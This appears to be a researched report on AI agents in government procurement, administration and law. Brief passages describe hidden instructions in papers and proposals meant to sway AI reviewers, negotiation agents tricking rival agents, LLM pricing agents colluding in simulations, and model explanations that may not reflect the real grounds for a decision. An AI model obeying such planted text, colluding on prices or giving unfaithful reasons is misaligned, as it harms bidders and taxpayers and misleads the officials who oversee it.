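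The 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, began using three AI agents for early contracting documents on 8 April 2026, according to Mission and Installation Contracting Command's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (2026). One helps with market research reports, another drafts work statements and the third reviews them. The brigade built them on GenAI.mil, and other Army contracting offices can copy their instructions and adapt them to their own templates. The command says the agents have sped up the writing and improved the documents, but gives no figures for either claim.

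Williams reports in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* that Pentagon staff have built about 100,000 agents, but that these ran in only about 25,000 sessions a day on average. Many of the agents are therefore probably idle on a typical day.

Other Army offices are testing AI on the whole package of documents that defines a purchase, which can run to hundreds of pages. ExecutiveGov's *Army Fast-Tracks Procurement With AI* (2026) reports that one office used a prototype for two supply contracts in fiscal 2025. Users still had to download the finished files and manually transfer them to the Army's contract-writing system. The Army also planned to pay for two AI tools to help officials choose between bids. Progress has been quick. *US Army to launch AI pilot project for acquisition workforce* (Albon, 2024) reported that when the Army announced its first generative AI pilot for purchasing staff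 in June 2024, an official could only hope that AI might one day write a contract.

Mistakes in these early documents cause delays later. An inconsistent package can lead to long exchanges of questions with companies, and sometimes to a protest. According to MeriTalk (2026), the National Guard's chief data officer told a conference that defence organisations have often struggled to explain their requirements to industry, and that agents could study old solicitations to find the gaps. A reliable drafting agent might therefore save more time by preventing these delays than by speeding up the drafting, but an agent that makes mistakes could add more time than it saves.

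| Step | What software does now | What would still take time with perfect agents |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Helps with wording and forecasts | Approving the need and finding the money |
| Market research | Drafts the report | Waiting for companies to reply |
| Work statement | Drafts and reviews it | Agreeing on what the unit wants |
| Solicitation | Drafts parts of it | Usually 15 days' public notice |
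| Bids | Helps companies write them | Usually at least 30 days for companies to bid |
| Evaluation | Decides small DLA orders; Army tools planned | Officials' judgement on larger purchases |
| Award | Awards small DLA orders | The contracting officer's decision |
| Protest | Helps companies write them | Up to 100 days at GAO |
| Delivery | Tracks orders | Hiring, manufacture, testing and transport |

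US law sets the notice and bidding periods in the table for larger purchases. Agencies can shorten them for urgent needs and for goods and services that companies already sell commercially, but hardly any company sells repairs to Army targets commercially. If a losing bidder protests to GAO soon enough after the award, the agency must normally suspend the contract until GAO decides. The European Union has similar rules for open competitions above certain values. Companies normally get at least 30 days to bid electronically, and the buyer waits at least ten days between naming the winner and signing. These waits are political bottlenecks, like the comment period for a new rule.

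### How long the Pentagon takes

GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the time from solicitation to signature for Pentagon contracts worth more than $250,000. The median fell from 41 days in fiscal 2019 to 32 in fiscal 2022, before generative AI could have had much effect. But for awards of $50 million or more, the median rose from 185 days to 255. Awards above $10 million accounted for 70% of the money, so an agency could award most of its contracts faster without speeding up most of its spending.

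Large government purchases have long been slow. In 1995 GAO found that federal computer contracts of $25 million or more took an average of 669 days to award. Edwards (2018) reported that a later GAO study of weapons contracts found waits from under 30 days to at least four years. These studies measured different kinds of contract, so they don't show a trend, but decades of better office software have not made large purchases quick.

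The time to award also varies widely with the kind of contract. In the 2024 study, the median was 21 days for an order under an existing contract, 97 for a stand-alone contract, and 179 for a new contract for future orders. Ordering from an existing contract, as agencies do under OneGov, may therefore save more time than any drafting tool would. Competition makes much less difference. In fiscal 2022, the median award took 31 days with competition and 35 without.

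For a stand-alone Army contract worth less than $10 million, such as the one for the targets, this stage took a median of 64 days. If companies had 30 of those days to bid, agents that did everything else instantly would cut the stage to 30 days, about half as long. A protest could add more time than the agents had saved.

GAO measured from the solicitation, though, and the 418th's agents work before that. Drafting and review for high-value contracts could take more than a year, according to an Army notice cited by ExecutiveGov. If agents cut that year to a month, the standard measure would not show the improvement. The Pentagon has a separate tool that records earlier dates for purchases above $250 million, but GAO found gaps in the data, and staff complained that the tool duplicated other systems. So even if the agents speed up this early work, the Pentagon may have trouble proving it.

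### Orders that no buyer sees

The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys bandages, bolts and spare parts in enormous numbers. In 2004 it introduced Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation (PACE), a system that could complete an order without human involvement. PACE could evaluate suppliers' quotes after three days for purchases of up to $3,000, and usually after 14 days for larger purchases of up to $100,000. It compared the quotes, checked the best one against its rules and signed in a contracting officer's name. If a purchase failed a check, PACE passed it to a human buyer, but according to one DLA guide, a successful item "is never viewed by a buyer".

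The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012) is an unusually detailed outside audit of software that makes purchasing decisions. From fiscal 2008 to 2010, the software, known as PACE, awarded 333,304 contracts worth about $1.5 billion with no person involved, or 62% of the awards it processed. The inspector general considered the automatic signatures unlawful, but the Defense Logistics Agency's lawyers disagreed.

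The audit's findings on price are better evidence about reliability. PACE judged whether prices were reasonable using the same percentage margin for every purchase, which came to $750 on a $3,000 item and $22,500 on a $90,000 one. The inspector general called the margin, which applied to 91,413 awards worth $1.3 billion, generally excessive. PACE had correctly followed poor instructions. DLA agreed to change them, and by April 2012 it planned to vary the margin with the size of the purchase.

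DLA still buys through an automated programme, which awarded about 151,311 contracts worth $1.086 billion in the year to May 2024 (Perry, 2025, *DLA’s Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades*). A team of 30 ran it, and DLA estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken more than 400 extra specialists. The average award was about $7,200. MeriTalk reports that DLA supports $55–60 billion of supply-chain activity a year, so these awards came to roughly 2% of it by value.

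For this small part of its spending, DLA achieved much of the result promised in the argument with software far simpler than today's AI. The conditions were favourable because the software bought standard items, could look up their past prices, and could hand difficult cases to a person. Bids to repair the Army's targets are harder to judge because they differ in staff, methods and experience as well as price. Language models can read such bids, which PACE could not, but judging them reliably is harder.

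The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) now has nearly 200 agentic AI bots running autonomously, according to its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts (Konkel 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). Roberts had been more cautious earlier in the year. In February he said AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and that he wanted them to support decisions rather than make them (Mahoney 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). In March the DLA was still exploring the idea of a "digital employee" (Collins 2026, *DLA's Adarryl Roberts Discusses AI/ML in Agency's Digital Transformation*).

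DLA may have moved very quickly between March and September, or some of the 200 may be simple bots with a new name. DLA already had 82 simple bots in 2020, according to FedScoop's *For the Defense Logistics Agency, it's all about the RPAs*. A bot that copies delivery records between systems can run autonomously without deciding anything important. The figure of 200 comes only from DLA, and a count of bots doesn't show how many of their actions were correct.

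### Hours saved and earlier deliveries

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) usually reports its gains from automation in hours. *Bot boost* claims that bots in one part of the agency handled more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours. That averages about 14 minutes a record and totals about a year's work for nine people. In 2020 the agency claimed more than 200,000 hours from its first 82 bots. Both totals are the agency's own figures, and neither measures whether soldiers received parts sooner. *The Human-AI Advantage* (Chada, 2026), a DLA video from June 2026, also mentions automating "millions of acquisition actions", but an action could be anything from a contract to a reminder.

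Like DLA, the US Interior Department lacks better measures. It uses three bots in its contracting work, and an official there said its quantitative measurement has room for improvement, according to FedScoop's *Interior Department finding momentum with modernization*. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining Procurement for the AI Era* (2024) recommends AI for manual tasks and compliance checks but offers no trial results for those uses.

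The old PACE audit is more useful here because it gives both award and delivery dates. For 15,462 urgent orders, PACE took an average of 23 days from request to award and 76 days from request to delivery. Instant awards would have cut the delivery time to 53 days, or to 67 if suppliers had kept the usual two weeks to quote for larger items.

The time saved on a single purchase can be much larger than the average. An urgent request in November 2007 for 40 medical headlamps, worth $1,389 in total, took 84 days to reach an award, and the headlamps arrived ten days later. Better purchasing could have delivered them nearly three months sooner. But the Defense Logistics Agency waits two to five years for some weapon parts, and saving 23 days would shorten even a two-year wait by only about 3%.

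AI could also bring deliveries forward without speeding up any purchase. In July 2026, DLA opened an Agency Transformation Center that will run for 18 months. According to Goulait (2026), in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*, one of its first projects is to let staff see in one place what every DLA warehouse holds, instead of searching several systems. If an agent finds a missing part in a warehouse in another state, nobody has to wait for a factory to make it. Deliveries could also come sooner if buyers use the hours AI frees to chase late suppliers.

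### Why weapons take longer

The Pentagon needs money for a new weapon before it can sign a contract. It usually starts planning a budget at least two years before the fiscal year it covers. If Congress then passes only a temporary budget, as it does in most years, the department generally can't start new programmes until the full budget becomes law, even if AI agents have the paperwork ready early.

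Testing a major weapon takes longer than signing the contracts for it. US law generally bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational tests, in which troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. GAO's 2025 review of major weapons programmes put the average time from programme start to first usable capability at almost 12 years. The 255-day median for large contracts is about 6% of that. Faster purchasing could save more than 6%, because most programmes sign several large contracts, but it could not cut the total from 12 years to two.

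AI might save more time in design. Engineers could use it to compare thousands of simulated versions of a weapon, write its software and analyse test results overnight. This could reduce the number of prototypes and failed tests. They would still have to carry out physical tests, such as firing a missile, and build another if it missed.

Production can limit how quickly the military gets even a proven weapon. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed with the Pentagon to raise output of its PAC-3 MSE missile interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 over seven years. AI agents could help find suppliers and plan the factory floor, but the company also needs machines, trained workers and rocket motors. AI purchasing agents should make more difference with cheap drones that companies already sell, because paperwork accounts for more of the wait and the Army can test a few in a field within days.

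### When bidders have agents too

If companies can use agents to write a bid in an afternoon instead of a month, more of them will bid. This gives small companies that can't afford professional bid writers a better chance, and more competition can lower prices. But the buyer will have more bids to evaluate. If the base normally receives five bids for its targets and spends 20 hours on each, evaluation takes 100 hours, while fifty bids would take 1,000 hours.

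Research funding gives an early sign of how AI may affect procurement. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after at least one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It suspected that AI had made this possible. In 2024 Britain's Cabinet Office had already told government buyers to expect more bids and more questions from bidders as companies started writing with AI.

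Buyers could ask companies for less writing and more evidence that they can do the work. GAO notes that OMB has encouraged agencies to use product demonstrations and video proposals, partly to save time. A demonstration is harder to fake than a written proposal, so demonstrations become more valuable as written proposals become easier to produce. But if 50 companies ask to show that they can repair a target, the base needs 50 appointments. AI-written proposals could thus shift more of the work to physical tests, which agents can't speed up much.

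A base could instead let AI make the first selection, but bidders would then tailor their proposals to it. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A bidder could hide similar text in a proposal, or learn which phrases raise a model's score. Buyers can strip out hidden text and compare the scores of several models. Phrases that raise scores are harder to catch, because they may look like good writing. Officials would be wise to read the leading bids and a sample of the rejected ones themselves.

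Keeping bids secret is another difficulty. US law forbids officials to disclose bids before an award, but an agent that evaluates several bids may have rivals' prices and designs in its memory at once. Officials can also leak sensitive information by accident. *Politico* reported in January 2026 that a senior official at the US civilian cybersecurity agency had put sensitive contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT. An approved internal tool reduces that risk, provided it keeps each purchase separate and doesn't carry one company's prices into talks with another.

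Those talks may soon take place between AI agents. In 2021, Walmart tried a chatbot that negotiated with people at 89 suppliers. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers in an average of 11 days and saved about 1.5%, according to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) by Remko Van Hoek and colleagues. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a competition in which AI agents bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Some entrants tried to trick the other side's agent into revealing its strategy. A government's AI agent would be a valuable target for such tricks if it had been given the maximum price its agency would pay.

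A government also has less freedom to bargain than Walmart. In a US competition, officials may not favour one bidder over another in their discussions, so an agent that gave one company a useful hint could cause a protest. Suppliers' agents may keep prices high without anyone telling them to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents did this in simulated markets and that agents behaved similarly in auctions. Competition law mostly targets agreements between companies, and in these cases there might be no agreement.

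Losing bidders can also use AI to protest contract awards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) received about 1,800 protests in fiscal 2024. In 2025 it dismissed a protest by Oready, a company whose filings cited nonexistent decisions, a typical chatbot error. Bad protests are easy to dismiss, but someone has to read them first, and the quality of AI-written protests will rise as models improve.

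An agency that let AI choose the winner might also struggle to defend its choice. In a protest, GAO reviews whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the solicitation's criteria. A score with no reasons attached would be easy to challenge. A model can produce reasons afterwards, but they may not be what led to the score. If an agent recorded the proposal passage behind each judgement as it worked, however, the award might be easier to defend than one based on a human panel's hurried notes.

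### Corruption and who sets the rules

A corrupt official needs some discretion to favour a bidder. She can write a requirement that only one company meets, reveal what rivals have bid, or score a proposal generously. Software that applies the same published rule to every bid removes some of these opportunities, and the software itself cannot be bribed. Albania's government made this argument in 2025 when it gave responsibility for public tenders to an AI "minister".

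Whoever configures the software decides how much price counts against quality, what margin is reasonable and which cases go to a human buyer. In PACE, one percentage governed the price check on more than 91,000 awards. There is no sign that anyone chose it corruptly, but a supplier who influenced it would have gained more than by bribing any single buyer. Some settings are also political choices. Perry reports that DLA's team has changed how its software selects purchases to reserve for small businesses and how it assesses firms owned by women.

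In one respect this makes corruption easier to catch, because an auditor can check one setting and a log of who changed it far more easily than the private motives of 400 buyers. However, this only helps if someone reviews the automated awards. At one Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supply centre, the inspector general found that only 27 of the 671 awards in the reviews it examined came from PACE. Another centre chose awards for review by size, which left out most automated ones. DLA has since tightened its oversight, and its *Defense Logistics Acquisition Directive* now includes an internal controls programme for automated purchasing systems.

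Removing discretion can also make purchasing worse. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), by Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, examined what Italian public bodies paid for ordinary goods, such as paper and desks, and estimated that 83% of the waste came from inefficiency that benefited no official. The rest came from corruption or similar motives. In a later experiment with the government of Punjab in Pakistan, *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Prat and two co-authors gave some purchasing officers more freedom from their monitors. Prices fell by 9% and quality did not suffer. On this evidence, an agent that helps honest officials find a better price may save more money than one that stops dishonest officials from choosing, at least where most officials are honest.

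Agents could help with both problems if the people who configure them don't also benefit from the purchases. A government could publish the scoring rules before companies bid, record every change, and let auditors test the system with invented bids. It would still have to monitor the steps before and after the award. If the military unit requesting the purchase secretly favours one company, an agent may write the unit's rigged requirement into a well-drafted work statement. A reviewing agent could notice that only one company qualifies, but an official would have to be willing to ask why. After the award, an inspector can still take a bribe to approve repairs that nobody made. Detecting this requires someone to check the equipment in person, for example by visiting a firing range to see whether its moving targets work.

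## AI agents in planning, analysis and administration

Mistakes in most other office work are harder to find than mistakes in purchasing. The argument's third premise requires agents to do this work reliably, and whether they can depends on the kind of work. A rent allowance, for example, can involve three kinds. An official applies settled rules by checking a family's income against the regulations. An analyst assesses options, such as raising the allowance by a tenth. If the housing ministry wants the rise and the finance ministry doesn't, somebody has to reconcile the two. An AI system could draft something useful for all three people, but the official's draft is much easier to check than the other two.

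### Applying settled rules

Ordinary software already does some of this work. In Estonia, it calculates income tax refunds and grants child benefits without an official's involvement, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulling automating late fees and other penalties*. To grant child benefits, it only has to look up the child's age and place of residence. AI agents are more useful when the facts are in a landlord's letter or three payslips that contradict each other, which a fixed program can't interpret.

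Reliability is easiest to measure here because most cases have a right answer. An agency can run an agent on last year's cases and have experienced officials recheck a random sample and every case where the agent disagreed with the original decision. Counting appeals would not be enough, because people who received too much money rarely appeal.

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on failures such as Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, often finds that designers concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it. When records didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a lack of reply as evidence of fraud. A test of whether MiDAS followed its rules might have found no problem, but the state later reviewed 22,427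 of the system's automatic fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

### Analysing options

AI is already good at the kind of analysis that resembles proofreading. Early in 2026 Estonians learned that a drafting error had exempted online casinos from tax for the year. Luukas Ilves, who co-wrote *The Agentic State*, gave the law and its amendments to Claude and Gemini, and said that both found the inconsistencies immediately. He then built a tool in a couple of hours that checks every bill before parliament for broken cross-references, impossible dates and wrong sums, according to ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills*. But Ilves already knew that this law contained a mistake, so his test doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise about sound laws. Parliament could find out by running the tool on several hundred old bills and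 comparing its warnings with the errors that later emerged.

An AI agent's comparison of policies is hard to check. If an agent forecasts the cost of a higher rent allowance, nobody will know whether it was right until the allowance has been in force for a year or two, and if the government rejects the rise, nobody will ever know. Officials can check the sources and arithmetic, or ask a second team to repeat the work, but they may not notice that the agent left out an option the minister would have preferred. As Rystrøm and colleagues point out, even an agent that only compiles evidence makes many small decisions about what to include and how to present it. Human analysts do this too, but a minister can consult several analysts with different views, whereas copies of one model will tend to leave out the same things.

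### Reconciling departments

An Estonian bill from 2026 that would let people register a code for an AI agent acting on their behalf shows what this work involves. The economics ministry allowed 12 days for comments, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia. Only the Government Office approved the bill by the deadline, ERR News reported in *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the text contradictory. The economics minister narrowed the plan, and the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026).

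Agents could have summarised the objections within minutes, found the contradictions before Cybernetica did and drafted several narrower versions. They might have found wording that more of the critics could accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write group statements for members of the British public who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

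But those participants gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas a ministry that agrees may lose money, staff or control of a database. It may also hide its real objection, and then an agent that reads every document will still miss it. Success is also hard to measure, because two ministries can agree quickly by leaving the disputed point vague. A better measure than speed would be how often they reopen the question in the following year.

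### What the trials measured

The best-known government trials tested assistants that act only when a user asks, so the results are indirect evidence about agents. In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that, by their own estimates, users saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

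Britain's Department for Business and Trade tested 1,000 Copilot licences over the same three months, using diaries, interviews and observed tasks. Most users were satisfied, and Copilot helped them write summaries and emails faster. But in the observed tasks, people analysed data in Excel more slowly and less well with Copilot. The department's 2025 evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, although measuring productivity was not one of its main aims. Both British results could be right, because an official can save 26 minutes on emails without her department getting more done.

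Gray Barrett, a US State Department official, told a conference in October 2026 that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He did not say how the savings were measured. His estimate is close to the British figure, which comes to two hours and ten minutes over a five-day week, but this agreement is weak support for either number because people judge their own time savings badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at estimating. Even if Barrett is right, the saving is 5% of a 40-hour week, which is useful to a department but small compared with the growth in what the models can do.

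*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) provides better evidence, drawn from official case records. It describes two internal control offices in the government of Brazil's Federal District. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other checks contracts and spending in the economic development department. Staff took a 20-hour course and then used free chatbots loaded with the relevant laws. In the health office, they asked the chatbot about the law without mentioning names or case numbers, and staff added the facts of each case themselves. A person reviewed every document in both offices.

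The average time a case spent in the health office fell by 18%, from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024. In the economic development office it halved, from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, while the number of technical reports rose from 66 to 122. These times come from the government's case-management system rather than from memory. However, Gomes compares each office only with itself a year earlier. He also taught the course, took charge of each office at the start of its trial and signed the health office's report on the results. He acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of his method from that of new leadership and reorganised workflows.

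His figures give further reasons for caution. The health office processed 1,581 cases in 2024, down from 1,752 in 2023, so cases may have moved faster partly because there were fewer of them. The economic development office had an unusually quiet 2024, and compared with 2023 its monthly output of reports rose by about half rather than by 85%. In the health office, the average time for cases about enforcing decisions fell from 17.8 days to 0.8. Staff can hardly have spent 17 days writing each document, so most of the reduction must have come from less waiting. AI could have cleared the queue, but so could a manager who told staff to deal with these cases first.

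Gomes concludes that the main barrier was a lack of training, because the staff could have used the same free chatbots before he arrived. If he is right, some offices could get more useful work from today's AI without waiting for better models or a new contract. But his cases don't show that agents could do the work alone, since people still reviewed every document.

### What a benchmark would have to test

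Officials who can't run their own trial may turn to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring. Rystrøm and colleagues used research on public administration to work out what a benchmark must do before its scores can help an agency decide. It should use tasks that public offices perform, with realistic documents and constraints. It should link those tasks into a whole process, so that a mistake in reading an application affects the later decision and letter. It should also report cost and fairness, meaning how well the agent serves different groups of people.

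Fairness needs its own measure because average accuracy can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose an agent decides 97% of claims correctly, roughly the target Ilves and Kilian propose. If nine tenths of applicants write in the national language and get a correct decision 98% of the time, the others get one only 88% of the time, which makes them six times as likely to get a wrong decision.

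The researchers used a language model to sort more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all their criteria. About 21% of the benchmarks reported cost and 2% reported fairness, but only one reported both. Just eight tested whole processes specific to the public sector, in fields such as courts, logistics and security. This count is approximate because, in a sample that people also labelled, the model applied the process label much more often than they did and the public-sector label somewhat less often.

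There is no good benchmark for government work, so a high score on an existing benchmark is weak evidence that agents do it well, though they still might. An agency's own rechecked cases would make a better test, because they are realistic and the models would not have seen them in training.

### Estonia's plans and its running services

Estonia has the most developed national programme for AI agents in government, though much of it is still planned. ICDS's *How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?*, the page for the Tallinn Digital Summit, claims that Estonia is already building the agentic state. It also gives the targets of the national programme, Eesti.ai, which include an economy 50% larger within a decade. These are hopes for the whole economy and don't measure what agents do in government offices.

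The services people can use today mostly rely on older technology. Estonians have digital identities and signatures, and agencies exchange data through a shared system called X-tee. Bürokratt, a network of AI assistants, covers more than 18 public organisations. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) calls it "an early glimpse" of government by agents. As the bank describes it, though, Bürokratt helps people find the steps and services they need but does not provide those services.

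Estonia's main project for AI agents is Aruait, or Reason Reserve in English. It runs from May 2026 to April 2028 on a budget of €1 million, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's project page, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*. The team will work out how an agency can check whom an AI agent represents and what it may do, then test one complete service process. This is useful groundwork, and Estonia can build on its existing identity system. But AI models will probably be far more capable by the time the project ends.

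Estonia's agent code has become more modest since June 2026, when Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that the country would be the first to give AI agents official digital identities. Under that plan, an owner could have restricted an agent to viewing data, for instance, or to acting within a fixed financial limit (ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026)). By October the economics minister was stressing that agents would not get their own identities. Instead, each person would register an extra code for one agent, and companies could not register any for now. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica told ERR News that registration achieves nothing unless the agent can also prove its identity as securely as an Estonian ID card does. Parliament still has to pass the bill.

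Estonia has been slower to set up the oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the Commission has criticised the delay and that the justice minister said the decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term. She attributed part of the delay to the EU's changes to its AI laws.

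Both Aruait and the agent code mainly concern agents that work for citizens and businesses, so neither would do much to speed up the work of the officials who receive applications. One of Estonia's e-residents, foreigners to whom the country gives a digital identity, already uses Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts, and only occasionally has to enter a security code himself.

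### Agentic flooding

AI agents can make it easier to deal with a government, so people may do so more often. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. Its definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

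Many people never claim a benefit or challenge a decision because they don't know they have the right, can't write a legal argument or dread the forms. An agent can find the entitlement, write the argument and track the deadlines. It may also improve the person's chances, which makes applying more attractive. Companies that take a share of successful claims have a reason to use agents to file as many as possible.

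The researchers searched for services affected by AI in 12 countries. From 2,288 candidates, they kept 84 cases, in 11 countries, in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed a change in demand to AI. Some German social courts blame AI-written claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters they receive are more than 4,000 pages long. In Brazil, people have applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to produce sophisticated text with little effort, and almost always handled the rest of the process themselves.

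Schmitz and colleagues found only moderate strain so far. Their study can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some surges began before ChatGPT existed. But they may have missed cases in which agents filled in forms, because officials notice a strange 40-page letter more easily than a neatly completed form.

A flood of AI-assisted submissions can use up the capacity that an office gains from its own agents. Suppose an appeals office receives 1,000 appeals a month and spends two hours on each, which takes all of its 2,000 staff hours. Its agents halve the time per appeal, but the applicants' agents raise the number of appeals by 55%, as in the German courts, and make each one take 30% longer to read and answer. The office then needs 2,015 hours a month, slightly more than it has.

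| Who uses agents | Appeals a month | Hours per appeal | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| the office | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| applicants | 1,550 | 2.6 | 4,030 |
| both | 1,550 | 1.3 | 2,015 |

When both sides use agents, the office is slightly busier than it was at the start, even though it works twice as fast. Without its agents, it could have decided only about 770 of the 1,550 appeals. The state gains if most of the extra appeals are justified, because the office then corrects many more wrong decisions than before. If they are baseless, the office does twice the work per hour but corrects no more wrong decisions. Faster decisions could also attract more appeals, since some people don't appeal when they expect to wait a year.

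Processing every valid claim quickly can also push spending over budget. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so it would need more money if AI agents helped everyone entitled to a benefit to claim it. Ministers and parliament would then have to raise the budget or cut the benefit, and faster processing would not make that choice easier.

Governments can also discourage requests by charging fees, limiting how many requests each person may make or requiring in-person appointments, and they can often do so quickly. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation on energy. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most floods of requests, but fees and appointments put off poorer and less confident people most, which would undo much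 of the good that agents could do. Redesigning a service around structured forms avoids this but can take years. In a quarter of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools of their own, mostly for a single step such as sorting public comments.

The study therefore recommends that governments identify their most exposed services before a surge comes and connect them to digital identity systems. Estonia is well placed to do this, and its limit of one registered agent per person might also help. An identity check lets a court cap the number of appeals each person files, but a single appeal could still run to 4,000 pages. To handle that, the court would need a page limit or an agent it can trust to read the whole appeal.

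## Legal authority to let software decide

A court might trust an agent to read a 4,000-page appeal, but it could not let the agent rule on it, because the law gives that power to judges. The argument's fourth premise, that governments will allow agents to act on their work, therefore depends partly on law. A public body needs a legal source, such as a constitution or a statute, before it can tax people, refuse them a licence or spend public money, whereas a company may generally do anything the law doesn't forbid. A public body can use its powers on people who never agreed to deal with it, and the legal source sets out who may use them and within what limits.

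Being good at a job doesn't give anyone the legal authority to do it. Caputo gives the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways. Its specialists understood railway charges better than judges or legislators did, and the law already required charges to be reasonable, so the commission began setting them. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never expressly granted that power. Congress granted it in 1906.

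An agent that merely appears to have authority cannot bind the government. In 1945 local representatives of a federal crop insurer told farmers in Idaho that it would cover their replanted wheat. Federal regulations excluded that wheat, and after a drought destroyed it, the Supreme Court ruled in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that the government did not have to pay. By the same reasoning, a company that filled an order from an unauthorised AI agent might be unable to hold the government to the agreed price.

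### Four roles in one decision

When a housing office refuses a family a rent allowance, one or more officials prepare the file, recommend a refusal, make the decision, and answer for it if the family appeals. Under most existing laws, an AI agent could prepare the file and recommend a refusal. It could also make the decision if a law allowed it. But it can't be answerable in the ordinary sense, because a tribunal can't fine it and switching it off would not compensate the family.

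A correct recommendation may achieve nothing until someone with the power to act on it does so. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) mentions a tax department whose model identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

### American rules

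US law reserves inherently governmental functions for federal employees. A 1998 statute defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. They include using discretion in applying the government's authority and making value judgements about payments and entitlements. Gathering information and giving advice normally fall outside the definition, so it roughly separates deciding from recommending.

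The statute's main purpose was to identify government work that private companies could compete to do, and it doesn't mention software. An agency could argue that an agent is a tool its employees use, like a calculator. This argument is convincing when an employee checks the result, but less so when a supplier hosts and updates the model and no employee sees its decisions. Guidance from 2011 gives agencies more discretion where existing policy limits the choice and officials regularly oversee it, so the legal case would be stronger for an agent with a narrow job than for one with a broad job.

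Purchasing has a stricter rule. A contracting officer holds a written warrant that states how far she may commit the government. The rules for choosing her refer to training, judgement and character, and were plainly written for people. The Defense Logistics Agency's PACE software got around this by signing in a contracting officer's name, though officials disagreed about whether that was lawful. An official with enough authority can sometimes approve a deal after someone without authority has made it. An AI agent's unauthorised order would not always be void, so long as a person took responsibility for it.

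American agencies must also give reasons. A court can set aside a decision if the agency didn't rationally connect the facts to its choice, and the court judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The reasons a model writes may not be the ones behind its answer, and Caputo points out that the real ones, if it has any, lie in patterns of activity that nobody can yet read reliably. Human officials can also give reasons other than their real ones, but an agency can test a model more thoroughly. If the model's stated reason for refusing an allowance is income, the agency can rerun the case with a lower income and see whether the answer changes.

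AI could also give people better explanations than they get now. A refused applicant often receives a form letter citing a regulation. Caputo suggests a model could instead tell her which medical evidence was missing and what she would need for an appeal. He would make sure the explanation reflects the actual grounds for the decision, since an agency could otherwise use it to discourage appeals.

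Current White House rules allow AI to influence serious decisions. A memorandum the budget office issued in April 2025 covers high-impact AI whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff, arrange suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration that was barely a year old, so these legal limits can change quickly.

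### European rules

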